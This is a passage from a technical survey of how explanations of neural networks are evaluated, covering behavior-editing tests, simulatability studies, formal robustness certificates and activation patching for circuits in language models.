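4. Have a judge score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and drop the investigations that score below 8 out of 10.

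In one investigation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum with parameters "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by the first parameter, rounds down, and adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma claimed that it returns 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma made it in 1 of 30.

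In further edits, the names "upper" and "lower" still led to errors 57% of the time, so the problem is names that sound like limits. Adding a comment that explained the parameters barely helped, and the error rate was still 73%. Changing only "max" to "a" cut it to about 17%, and changing only "min" to "offset" cut it to about 7%. The mistake mostly requires both names, so changing either one reveals the cause. The toy classifier is the reverse case, because removing one phrase there changes nothing.

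Karvonen and colleagues label the test items using the results of the experiments rather than the agent's explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each item claims that a certain edit would change how often a behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points, label it false if the change was at most 15, and discard everything in between. This keeps chance variation from deciding the labels, but it also limits the test to very large and very small effects. For example, if a behavior occurs 40% of the time, an edit that eliminates it changes the rate by only 40 points, so the item is discarded.

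Three filters then remove claims whose mechanism is vague, edits whose effect doesn't reproduce, and edits that change several things at once. For Gemma, filtering and balancing the labels reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294. The filters are used because some effects look unpredictable in principle, such as a story's hero changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit. That's reasonable, but the filters also remove some of the behavior that people would find hardest to explain. Karvonen and colleagues reran their main tests without filters and reached the same conclusions.

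They used the claims to evaluate three tools that read a model's activations. An activation oracle answers questions about them, a natural language autoencoder describes them in English, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them into features with short labels. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted whether each claim was true, either from the conversation alone or with help from one tool. The score is the chance that it rates a random true claim as more likely to be true than a random false one. Opus scored 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. GPT-5.5 didn't benefit either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got worse, falling from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural language autoencoder.

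The tools changed Opus's predictions, but the helpful and harmful changes roughly canceled out. The natural language autoencoder usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims examined.

Similar tools had done well in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk and an investigator had to find it. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because an implanted quirk appears in the activations but not in the prompt. In CHIVE, the cause is already in the prompt, where Opus can read it. A tool can therefore pass on one collection of behaviors and fail on another, even when the task in both tests is to find the cause of what the model did.

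The tools could only read activations, not change them, because a predictor that could intervene might in effect run the experiment. This restriction makes it hard to know what counts as a good score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

### Why the two studies disagree about self-explanations

Karvonen and colleagues also asked models to explain their own unexpected behavior. Five simulators, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted the claims with and without the explanation. Explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did not improve their predictions. After training on CHIVE's explanations, the models gave confident, specific accounts that helped weak simulators but misled strong ones.

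Mayne and colleagues tested the same 8B Qwen model and found a normalized gain of 29.2%. Unlike Karvonen and colleagues, they let the model reason before answering. This is unlikely to be the main reason their results differ, because the Gemma 3 models don't reason first and still had gains of 17.5% to 36.5% on Mayne and colleagues' test.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks account for the difference, and they probably do account for much of it. When a model classifies a patient, its only information about that patient is a short list of features in the prompt, and a sensible explanation mentions some of them. CHIVE selects for unexpected behavior, and much of that behavior consists of mistakes. If Gemma had been able to detect that the names "max" and "min" were misleading it, it probably wouldn't have made the mistake. The drop from 42.8% on diabetes records to 6.0% on car dilemmas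 also shows how much the task can matter within one study.

The source of the edits could matter too. Hong and Roth kept the explanations fixed and used a single simulator, yet gains ranged from 1.0 to 23.4 points, so changing only the edits can reduce a gain to almost nothing. CHIVE's agent designs its edits to test particular theories about the cause, including some that turn out to be false, and an explanation may not address those theories. Mayne and colleagues also tried edits written by a language model, on questions about social stereotypes. Qwen 3 32B's normalized gain was only 9.4%, compared with 35.6% in the main test, and Gemma 3 27B's was 2.9%, compared with 34.9%. But the topic changed along with the edits, and gains were also low on the car dilemmas, which involve social values too, so the edits, the topic or both could have lowered the gains.

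The simulators' strength is a less likely cause. In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations raised accuracy by 11.9 points for one of the weakest simulators and by 4.8 points for the strongest. In CHIVE, untrained explanations didn't help even the weakest simulator.

The information the simulator gets without the explanation could matter more. Mayne and colleagues' simulators got only the model's answer, while CHIVE's got the whole response. In the randomNum case, that response includes Gemma's step-by-step work through the function, so a separate explanation has less to add. One could test this by having an agent design edits to the patient records, which would keep the task fixed, and by giving both studies' simulators the same information.

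### Simulators that bypass the explanation

A small gain can also mean that the simulator didn't use a good explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with text classifiers. The simulators receive a task description, examples of the classifier's predictions and explanations of how it works, then predict its labels for new texts. The classifier gets half of the new texts wrong, so a simulator that always gave a text's correct label would score 50%.

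Given only the task description and the class names, one simulator scored above 70% on several datasets. The classifier got half of the texts right. Even if the simulator labeled all of those correctly, it would still have to match 40% of the classifier's mistakes to reach 70%, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. It could match them without any information about the classifier, presumably because the same texts are hard for both models.

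Explanations helped three of the four simulators slightly, and their content seemed to matter less than one would hope. In one dataset, the task is to identify a person's occupation from a short biography. One method linked "dentist" to words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another listed "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against it. On a set of dentists, physicians and surgeons, the average score was 71.2% with either method. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score.

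Poché and colleagues conclude that the simulators mostly solve the task themselves, though they note that this doesn't prove the explanations went unused. The clearest gains came on emotion labels that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where solving the task directly works less well.

An earlier remedy was to hide the class names, so that the simulator must predict "Class_0" instead of "surgeon". To test it, Poché and colleagues added a trivial explanation that only names the class the classifier predicted. This explanation beat every real method because it reveals that Class_0 means surgeon. They recommend including a baseline like this in any test with hidden names, and testing on more of the classifier's errors. Hase and Potts' filter, which selects cases where the simulator and model disagree, takes the second recommendation further.

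An explanation can also raise the simulator's accuracy by helping with the task instead of describing the model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) pair two questions about the same Wikipedia passage and have GPT-5 mini predict a model's answer to the second. Llama 3 8B's chains of thought raised GPT-5 mini's rate of exact predictions by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for other models' answers, so about three-quarters of the gain isn't specific to Llama. In one pair, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The chain of thought includes the observation that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, which would help a simulator predict the answer of any model that reads the passage carefully.

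Chains of thought may have an advantage only on questions like these, where they added 18 to 24 points and explanations written after the answer added 3 to 4. On StrategyQA the two kinds were about equal, and on Mayne and colleagues' records the explanations written for users did better than the chains of thought.

Mayne and colleagues checked for the same problem by replacing each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. Qwen 3's normalized gain fell only from 34.2% to 31.2%, and across the five families, borrowed explanations kept between 88% and 95% of the gain. They regard the remaining 1.7 to 4.3 points as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would affect each model. Neither was better at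 predicting itself.

A large share of the gain remains when the explanation comes from a different model, and this share is harder to interpret. Models trained on similar data may use similar criteria, so one model's explanation can be true of both. But some of the gain comes from correcting a bias in the simulators, which expect too much change. When the model's answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation, and 12% to 20% with one. A general reminder that small differences often don't matter might produce some of that improvement. Comparing a self-explanation with another model's explanation, instead of with none, better shows how much it reveals about the particular model.

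## Regions covered by a proof

All the tests described so far try a limited number of edits, so an explanation can pass because nobody tried the edit that breaks it. An explanation that holds for 100 randomly drawn edits could still fail on up to 3% of the edits the generator can produce, at 95% confidence. A certificate removes this uncertainty by proving something about every input in a stated region, usually that the model's label stays the same.

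### Regions for text

A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and most proofs about text describe the region they cover in terms of embeddings. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) defines two such regions. An ε-ball contains every point within distance ε of a word's embedding. A nearest-word box is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the *k* words closest to the original. In the region for a whole text, each word's embedding can vary independently within its own ball or box.

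A synonym table instead lists the allowed replacements for each word, and the region contains every text the table permits. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) allows up to eight replacements per word. Each word then has up to nine options, counting the original, so a text of *n* words has up to 9ⁿ versions.

| Words in the text | Versions with at most two words changed | Versions with any number changed |
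|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,961 | 3.5 billion |
| 20 | 12,321 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 100 | 317,601 | 2.7 × 10⁹⁵ |

At a million texts a second, checking every version of a 20-word sentence would take about 385,000 years.

Verifiers, the programs that search for these proofs, avoid this by handling the whole region at once. They start with the range of each input number and work out the range of each later number, layer by layer. Suppose a unit computes 2*a* − *b*, where *a* is between 0 and 1 and *b* is between 0.5 and 1. Its output must be between −1 and 1.5. If the final ranges show that the predicted label always scores highest, no edit in the region can change the label.

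These ranges are often wider than necessary. If a unit subtracts a number between 0 and 1 from itself, the result is always 0, but this method gives a range from −1 to 1. The method may therefore fail to prove something true, although it never proves anything false. A verifier can get tighter ranges by splitting the problem into smaller cases, but the number of cases can grow exponentially. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that proving a label stays the same is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every network, though verifiers have improved rapidly.

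### The smallest explanation that holds throughout a region

La Malfa and colleagues call a set of words *E* a robust explanation if keeping those words fixes the label, whatever the other words do within the region:

*M*(*x*′) = *M*(*x*) for every *x*′ in *B*\_*E*(*t*).

Here *M* is the model, *x* is the embedded form of the original text *t*, and *B*\_*E*(*t*) is the part of the region in which the words in *E* stay the same. The user assigns each word a weight, and an optimal robust explanation is such a set with the lowest total weight. If all words have the same weight, it is the smallest such set. This is a strict version of sufficiency, in which the other words are changed rather than removed and a single exception refutes the claim.

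The toy classifier shows how the search works. The review is again "The plot is not good and the acting is dull". The region allows "not good" to become "not great" and "dull" to become "tedious".

1. The search proposes the empty set. The verifier finds a counterexample, "The plot is not great and the acting is tedious", which the classifier labels "positive".
2. The counterexample changes both phrases, so a robust explanation must keep at least one of them. The search proposes "dull".
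3. The verifier proves that the label is always "negative" while "dull" is present, and the search stops.

Each proposal is the smallest set that contains at least one changed word from every counterexample so far, so no smaller explanation can exist. An explanation that lists only "dull" doesn't show that "not good" would have worked equally well, although La Malfa and colleagues can also compute all the smallest explanations. The proof does handle the overdetermination that tests of one change at a time miss, because the region includes the text with both phrases changed. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) make the general point that two features can each be irrelevant to a network on their own but critical together.

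On real networks, this search often had trouble finishing. Counterexamples with few changed words rule out more candidate explanations, so La Malfa and colleagues sped up the search with quick attacks that look for them. For one tweet, this reduced the time from over two hours to about 25 minutes. Another algorithm, which looks for the largest set of words that can safely vary, took 0.44 seconds on the same tweet but was slower than the improved search on some other texts.

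By choosing the size of the region, ε, an evaluator can get an explanation of anything from no words to all ten for the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings". The smallest robust explanation is already the whole review at ε = 0.1. If no edit in the region changes the label, the explanation is empty, as Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) note in *VERIX*. A set of words that is robust in one region is also robust in any region inside it, so the smallest explanation never shrinks as ε increases.

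La Malfa and colleagues used boxes for most of their experiments, because *k* was easier to interpret than ε and the proofs were faster.

### Anchors under a stricter test

Anchors also looks for a small set of words that fixes the prediction, but it tests the set by sampling. The set's precision is the share of sampled edits that leave the label unchanged when the chosen words stay in place. A robust explanation has a precision of 1 for any edits drawn from within its region, but a precision close to 1 doesn't guarantee that an explanation is robust.

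La Malfa and colleagues checked Anchors' explanations against boxes around the nearest 15 words for one type of network and 25 for another. They expected the explanations to do fairly well, because the boxes are small compared with the range of edits Anchors samples.

| Network and texts | Average precision of Anchors | Explanations robust throughout the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, movie reviews | 0.996 | 12.5% |
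| Fully connected, tweets | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional, movie reviews | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional, tweets | 0.971 | 5.4% |

The samples were small, with 40 texts per dataset, but the gap between the columns is far too large to be due to chance.

The stricter test differs from the one in the other column because it looks for the worst case instead of an average, and because its boxes contain points that are not the embedding of any word. A counterexample at such a point would break the guarantee even if no real text could produce it. One could separate the effects of these two differences by checking how many of the explanations fail when the other words are replaced only with real words from the boxes.

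La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that Anchors was not designed to give this guarantee. Their method can repair an Anchors explanation by adding the fewest words needed to make it robust.

### Between sampling and proof

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, seek a weaker guarantee than a proof that covers every edit. They keep the features that an explanation selects, blank out the rest, and then restore a few of the blanked features at random. In one example, the model correctly classified a photograph of a loggerhead turtle from only the patches that LIME selected, but restoring three more patches changed the prediction to "coral reef".

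An explanation has hard stability at radius *r* if restoring any *r* or fewer features leaves the label unchanged. Soft stability measures how often the label stays the same:

*τ*ᵣ = Pr[*f*(*x* ⊙ *α*′) = *f*(*x* ⊙ *α*)].

Here *f* gives the model's label, *x* ⊙ *α* is the input with only the features in *α* visible, and *α*′ is chosen at random from all sets that add at most *r* features to *α*. Hard stability means *τ*ᵣ is exactly 1.

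To estimate *τ*ᵣ, the evaluator draws *N* of these sets, runs the model on each, and counts how often the label stays the same. The estimate is within *t* of the true rate, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, if

*N* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*t*²).

With *t* and *δ* both at 0.1, this requires 150 samples. Reducing both to 0.01 raises the number to 26,492. The number doesn't depend on the size of the model or the length of the input, so the method works on models far too large for a full proof.

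Fewer samples are enough if the label stays the same in all of them. The requirement is then *N* ≥ ln *δ* / ln(1 − *t*), which is 22 samples when *t* and *δ* are both 0.1. Jin and colleagues call this certifying hard stability, but the name is too strong, since up to 10% of the sets could still change the label with these values.

The meaning of *τ*ᵣ also depends on how the evaluator samples. The photographs in the study have 196 patches, and each explanation selects 49 of them, leaving 147 blank. There are 529,544 ways to restore at most three blank patches. Of these, 98% restore exactly three and only 0.03% restore a single patch, so the rate almost entirely reflects the largest edits allowed.

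The definition also compares each label with the model's label for the explanation alone, not for the full input. An explanation could therefore be perfectly stable even if the selected features led the model to a different answer than the full input did, so an evaluator has to check separately whether the two answers match.

Jin and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP, two gradient-based methods and random selections. On photographs, LIME and SHAP were the most stable, and every method did better than random selections. On tweets classified by RoBERTa, the methods were much harder to tell apart, so the test appears less useful for comparing explanations of text.

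The main competing method, an earlier one, does prove hard stability, but for a smoothed version of the classifier. Smoothing means averaging the model's predictions over many randomly edited copies of the input. Here, each copy keeps each feature with probability *λ*, and the proof can cover at most 1/(2*λ*) restored features. To cover two features, *λ* has to be 0.25, so each copy loses three-quarters of the visible features on average and the classifier becomes less accurate. A little smoothing, with *λ* at 0.5 or more, usually raised the sampled stability rate with little loss of accuracy.

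### Robust predictions and robust explanations

Most researchers who certify text classifiers aim to protect them against attackers who swap words for synonyms. A successful proof shows that no combination of allowed swaps changes the label, but it doesn't identify which words the label depends on. In La Malfa and colleagues' terms, it proves that the empty explanation is robust. Finding a nonempty robust explanation is harder because each proposed set of words requires a separate proof attempt.

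A robust prediction also doesn't imply a stable explanation, since replacing "dull" with "tedious" in the toy review keeps the label but changes the correct explanation.

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certifies predictions by smoothing. It makes many copies of a text, replaces each word in a copy with a random word from a pool of related words, and takes the label the model gives most often. Swapping a word for a synonym changes only part of its pool. If a share *q* of the pool stays the same for each of *m* swapped words, the share of copies that get any label can change by at most 1 − *q*ᵐ. The most common label therefore can't change if its lead over the next label is more than twice this amount.

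With two replaceable words and *q* = 0.9, the limit is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so the leading label needs a lead of more than 0.38. With ten such words, it would need a lead of more than 1.30, which is impossible because a lead can't exceed 1. If *q* is 0.99, a lead of 0.20 is enough for ten words.

On IMDB reviews, Ye and colleagues certified correct labels for 87.35% of texts with a smoothed version of BERT. By comparison, an attack on ordinary BERT reduced its accuracy from 91% to 20.1%. The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not BERT itself, and it holds only at a stated confidence level because the leading label's margin is estimated from sampled copies of the text. On Amazon reviews, with a smaller network, Ye and colleagues certified only 24.92% of texts.

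In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) extended smoothing certificates to reordered, inserted and deleted words. They used a different type of random noise for each kind of edit, although their certificate for insertions can also cover the other kinds.

Bouri and colleagues try to make the model itself less sensitive. They bound how fast its output can change and how fast that rate can change, then train the model to keep both bounds small. For an edit that moves the input numbers by *δ*ⱼ, the change in an output is at most

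Σ *M*ⱼ|*δ*ⱼ| + ½ Σ *T*ⱼₖ|*δ*ⱼ||*δ*ₖ|,

where *M*ⱼ bounds the first derivatives and *T*ⱼₖ the second.

The reported 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on a set of Yahoo questions is the share of correctly classified texts for which one particular search found no harmful synonyms. It doesn't count proofs, and a better search might have found harmful synonyms for more of these texts. The model's ordinary accuracy was 63.3%, down from 72.6% with standard training. If the tested texts are typical, the model would classify about 57% of all texts correctly and the search would find no harmful synonyms for them.

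### How large a model a proof can handle

La Malfa and colleagues' networks had at most 20,000 parameters and represented each word with only five numbers, although some of the reviews were 100 words long. Later researchers have handled larger networks mainly by accepting explanations that may not be the smallest possible.

Wu and colleagues let features vary one at a time and keep a feature in the explanation only if the verifier finds a counterexample. The result is minimal, meaning that the guarantee fails if any feature is dropped, but testing the features in another order might give a smaller set. Boumazouza and colleagues give an example in which two features form a minimal explanation, but a third feature alone would have been enough. Their method uses approximate ranges to let many features vary at once, and produced explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network, on which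 exact methods are impractical. The guarantee still holds, but looser ranges can leave unnecessary features in the explanation.

The verifier's time limit can also change the explanation. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) gives the example of a network trained on breast cancer data with nine features. The verifier proves that features 1 to 5 and 8 can vary without changing the prediction, finds a counterexample for feature 6, and runs out of time on features 7 and 9. The standard procedure puts features 6, 7 and 9 in the explanation, although 7 and 9 may not matter.

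De Palma and colleagues instead mark feature 7 as unknown and let it vary during later checks. The verifier then finds counterexamples for both 8 and 9, so feature 8 moves into the explanation. For a handwritten digit and a network with about 230,000 nonlinear units, the standard explanation covers much of the image, but the pixels with actual counterexamples cover only a small part.

Proofs for transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are less advanced. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, describe the field as still at "a very early stage". Transformers repeatedly multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, which makes tight ranges hard to compute. Liu and colleagues developed tighter ranges for these products and tested them on ten sentiment classifiers, including TinyBERT, a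 compressed version of BERT. TinyBERT appears to be about the largest language model with published proofs that hold with certainty for the model itself. Those proofs are about predictions in ε-balls, and a search for the smallest explanation would need many such proofs.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) confirms that the checks behind provable explanations do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models. Researchers have begun to prove claims about small circuits, but *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) says it does not aim to verify whole language models.

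Smoothing can handle much larger models because it only needs their outputs. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies it to large language models. Its certificate is for a majority vote over edited copies, and it holds with a chosen probability. A language model first reduces the text to its most important words, and the certificate covers edits to this shortened text. It doesn't directly cover an edit to the full text that would change which words the reduction step keeps.

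### Choosing the region

A proof rules out exceptions within its region, including rare ones that sampling can miss or that can be hidden in an average. The evaluator still has to choose the region, and every region used for text has problems.

A nearest-word box contains many points that don't correspond to words. A five-dimensional box has 32 corners, so a box around 15 words has at least 17 corners that don't match any of them. The proof is still safe because all 15 words are inside the box, but the explanation can be longer than real replacements would require. If ε is small enough, an ε-ball contains no other word, and the proof covers no other text.

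Both regions also depend on the embeddings. La Malfa and colleagues trained theirs on sentiment classification, which tends to place words with similar sentiment close together. The nearest words to "dull" are therefore likely to be other negative words, which makes it easier to prove that the label stays "negative". Another model with different embeddings could have a different region for the same review and the same *k*, so comparing the lengths of the two models' explanations would be misleading.

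Synonym tables contain only real words, but they don't account for context. Ye and colleagues treat two words as synonyms in any sentence if their vectors are similar enough. If a table listed "endure" as a synonym for "last", the region would include "endure year's taxes", and a proof would have to cover it. The table may also omit the edit that matters most. If it doesn't list "tedious" under "dull", a proof could fail to show that the toy classifier ignores "tedious".

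These choices matter when auditors use proofs to look for bias. La Malfa and colleagues count a decision as biased if changing only protected words, such as people's names, can change the label somewhere in the region. This happens exactly when every robust explanation includes at least one protected word. They found such a bias in one movie review with boxes around the 27 nearest words, and in another with boxes around the nearest 375. Because a larger box contains the smaller ones, increasing *k*, the number of nearest words, can only add to the decisions that count as biased. An auditor who chose a small enough *k* could prove that a decision is unbiased even though it counts as biased with a larger *k*.

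## Tests inside the model

A circuit is a claim about a model's components, so evaluators test it by overwriting activations instead of editing the text. The replacement values they choose are the test's neighborhood.

### Activation patching

GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. To find the components behind it, they use activation patching, for which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a recipe. Applied to this sentence, it goes like this:

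1. Choose a second prompt that differs in the respect of interest, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for".
2. Run the model on the second prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the original sentence, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" falls.
5. Repeat for the other components.

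The components are often attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's. To test a whole circuit, the evaluator overwrites everything outside it at once. If the circuit does the task, the model should still give "Mary" the higher probability.

The usual score compares logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next words before it turns them into probabilities:

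logit difference recovered = (patched logit of "Mary" − patched logit of "John") / (original logit of "Mary" − original logit of "John") × 100.

Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a logit of 16 and "John" a logit of 12, a difference of 4. Overwriting everything outside the circuit changes the logits to 14.5 and 11.5, a difference of 3, so the circuit recovers 75% of the original difference. A score above 100% means "Mary" leads "John" by more with the circuit alone than in the full model, and a negative score means "John" has the higher logit with the circuit alone.

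The evaluator can also patch in the other direction, by running the model on the second prompt and restoring activations from the original. The two directions can find different components. For example, the toy classifier might have one component that detects "not good" and another that detects "dull", either of which is enough for "negative". Overwriting one changes nothing, because the other still works, but restoring either one in a run on a harmless review brings "negative" back. If the classifier needed both phrases, overwriting would find both components and restoring them one at a time would find neither.

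### What a replacement value removes

The simplest replacement for a component's activation is zero. Other options are random noise, the component's average activation over a set of prompts, and its activation on one other prompt (resampling). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is arbitrary, since nothing in training makes it neutral.

These replacements remove different information. Suppose an activation is 10 whenever the next word should be a name, plus 2 if that name is "Mary" or minus 2 if it is "Nora". It is 12 on the original sentence. The second prompt is the same sentence with "Nora" in place of "Mary".

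| Replacement | New value | "A name comes next" | Which name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Lost | Lost |
| Mean of the two prompts | 10 | Kept | Lost |
| Resampled from the Nora prompt | 8 | Kept | Changed to "Nora" |

Both prompts call for a name, so the part of the activation that reflects this is the same in each. Averaging and resampling remove only what varies across the chosen prompts, so they leave this part unchanged. A circuit can therefore pass the test even if it leaves out whatever makes the model predict a name.

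The choice of second prompt determines what varies. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to change the names in a similar sentence:

| Names in the second prompt | What patching can trace |
|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | The indirect object's name and its position |
| Mary and John … Mary | Its name but not its position, since the answer is still the second name |
| John and Mary … Alice | Whether a name is repeated at all |
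| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the components relevant to the task |

A test edit can miss the parts of a circuit that handle information the edit leaves unchanged. In one task in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the two prompts in each pair shared a variable name, which differed between pairs. Patching within pairs therefore missed the part of the circuit that copies the name. Averaging over the whole dataset revealed that part and generally gave more complete circuits.

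### Noise against other names

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, made the first systematic comparison of these choices. They damaged a prompt, then restored the model's components one at a time. To damage the prompt, they either added strong random noise to the embeddings of key words or swapped in related words, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower".

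An influential earlier study used noise to argue that language models recall facts mainly in their early-middle layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, using both noise and swapped words. The peak in those layers was two to five times higher with noise, and it hardly stood out with swapped words. They don't conclude that the noise result was false. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, swapped words gave the sharper peak.

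They also tried to recover 13 of the main attention heads, from five classes, in the published circuit for indirect objects. When they measured effects by the probability of the correct name, adding noise and swapping words each found six of the 13, but not the same six. Only swapping words found any of the three "name movers", which copy the answer to the output, and it found just one. Neither of the two heads that detect a repeated name was found by swapping words, while noise found one.

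Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the mechanism instead of just removing information. This would be the same out-of-distribution problem that deleting words causes. On ordinary sentences, the name movers give 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. When the second "John" is swapped for "Mary", they attend in the same way to "John", which is now the correct name. With noise, they give 0.26 of their attention to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers recovers the whole logit difference after a swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

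They call this evidence tentative and recommend swapping words where possible. The choice of words to swap also matters. Damaging only the second "John" missed most of the name movers, while damaging the first two names revealed all three with almost every technique. Measuring probability can also hide a component. Some heads work against the correct answer, and if the damaged prompt gives that answer a probability of 3%, restoring such a head can lower it by at most three percentage points.

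### Six choices and one circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation, their general word for overwriting activations to remove information:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons
- whether to overwrite components, connections between them, or whole paths from input to output
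- what values to write in
- whether to overwrite at every word position or only some
- whether to destroy the original signal or restore it
- whether to edit the circuit or everything outside it

They reviewed seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

They then retested the indirect-object circuit, which Kevin Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2. Wang's team reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference when they replaced the activations of the heads outside it with averages from prompts with three unrelated names. Their edits took account of word position.

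| Change to the original test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Overwrite connections instead of heads | Rises to nearly 150% on average |
| Resample instead of averaging | Falls |
| Overwrite at every word position | Falls |
| Use more prompts for the average activations | Rises |
| Use only prompts ordered like "John and Mary … John" | Higher than for "Mary and John … John" |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Rises substantially |

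The first row is the most worrying for this circuit. Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections, but overwriting only the heads outside it leaves intact every connection between the heads inside it, including connections that aren't in the circuit. Under the stricter test, which is closer to what they claimed, the circuit prefers the correct name about 1.5 times as strongly as the full model does, so the circuit as described matches the model less well than the 87% suggests.

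Arithmetic explains the last row. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The totals are equal, so the circuit recovers 100% overall, but the percentages for the two prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. If the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits, the denominator is close to zero and the percentage can be very large. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a post by the same researchers, reports scores above 10,000% for some prompts.

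Large errors in both directions can therefore average out to nearly 100%. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) used resampling and looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. The indirect-object circuit and one for completing Python documentation failed to match the model even on ordinary inputs from their own tasks.

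Miller and colleagues found a larger difference in another case, a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. The circuit did well when they replaced the activations outside it with averages, but its accuracy fell to zero when they resampled those activations from prompts about athletes in other sports. Averaging removes the information about the sport, so a model with no other information guesses correctly a third of the time. Resampling adds information about a different sport, which pushes the model toward a wrong answer. The main claim of the researchers who found the circuit still holds, though, because they only wanted to locate where the model recalls the sport, and overwriting the circuit itself destroyed performance with either kind of value.

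### Whether the replacement defines the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task." They recommend replacing activations with zeros if a circuit for indirect objects should include whatever makes the model predict a name, and with averages if the circuit should only choose between names.

Miller and colleagues' best evidence comes from Tracr models, tiny transformers that researchers compile from a written program, so the correct circuit is known. One program outputs the share of letters so far that are "x". One connection in this model carries only each letter's position, which is the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero removes the position, while resampling replaces it with the same position, so the connection counts as part of the circuit only under the zero test. An earlier study had used zeros to decide the correct circuit but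 resampling to search for it, and its three search methods looked imperfect. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both and had every method test connections, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

A commenter on their post objected that averaging over ordinary web text should work as well as zeros, and the reply accepted that the original wording was imprecise. Most web text doesn't call for a name next, so an average over it would remove the expectation of a name. "Mean ablation" therefore doesn't specify a test unless the evaluator also names the prompts used to compute the mean.

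This explains the difference between zeros and averages well, but not everything in the table. Averaging over about four prompts reproduces the published 87%, and using more raises the score. Neither the number of prompts nor the order of averaging changes the model's task. Miller and colleagues suspect that an average over so few prompts still points toward particular wrong names, which would be a measurement error.

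### Later circuit tests

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, makes methods easier to compare by using the same models, datasets and altered prompts that supply replacement activations. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes the benchmark's two tracks. The circuit track scores circuits of many sizes and takes the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, so a method can't win by choosing one convenient size. The other track tests whether a method can find where a model represents a concept, by changing the concept there and checking whether the behavior changes as expected. Entrants in the circuit track did particularly well by combining several methods or by filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

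Using the same edits makes it fair to compare methods, but the winning method may still do worse with other replacement values. Circuits found since 2024 vary widely in how much their scores depend on those values. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports a circuit with only 0.43% of a model's connections and a faithfulness of 0.95 on specially written pairs of prompts. Its faithfulness was poor when the replacement values were zeros or dataset averages. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models to concentrate a behavior in fewer connections, used resampled activations. When it switched to averages, circuits for the Python documentation task scored 0.00 in a Gemma model and a Llama model but 0.92 in a smaller Llama. Sensitivity seemed to rise with the share of connections overwritten. If so, the small circuits that people find easiest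 to understand are also the most sensitive to the choice of replacement values.

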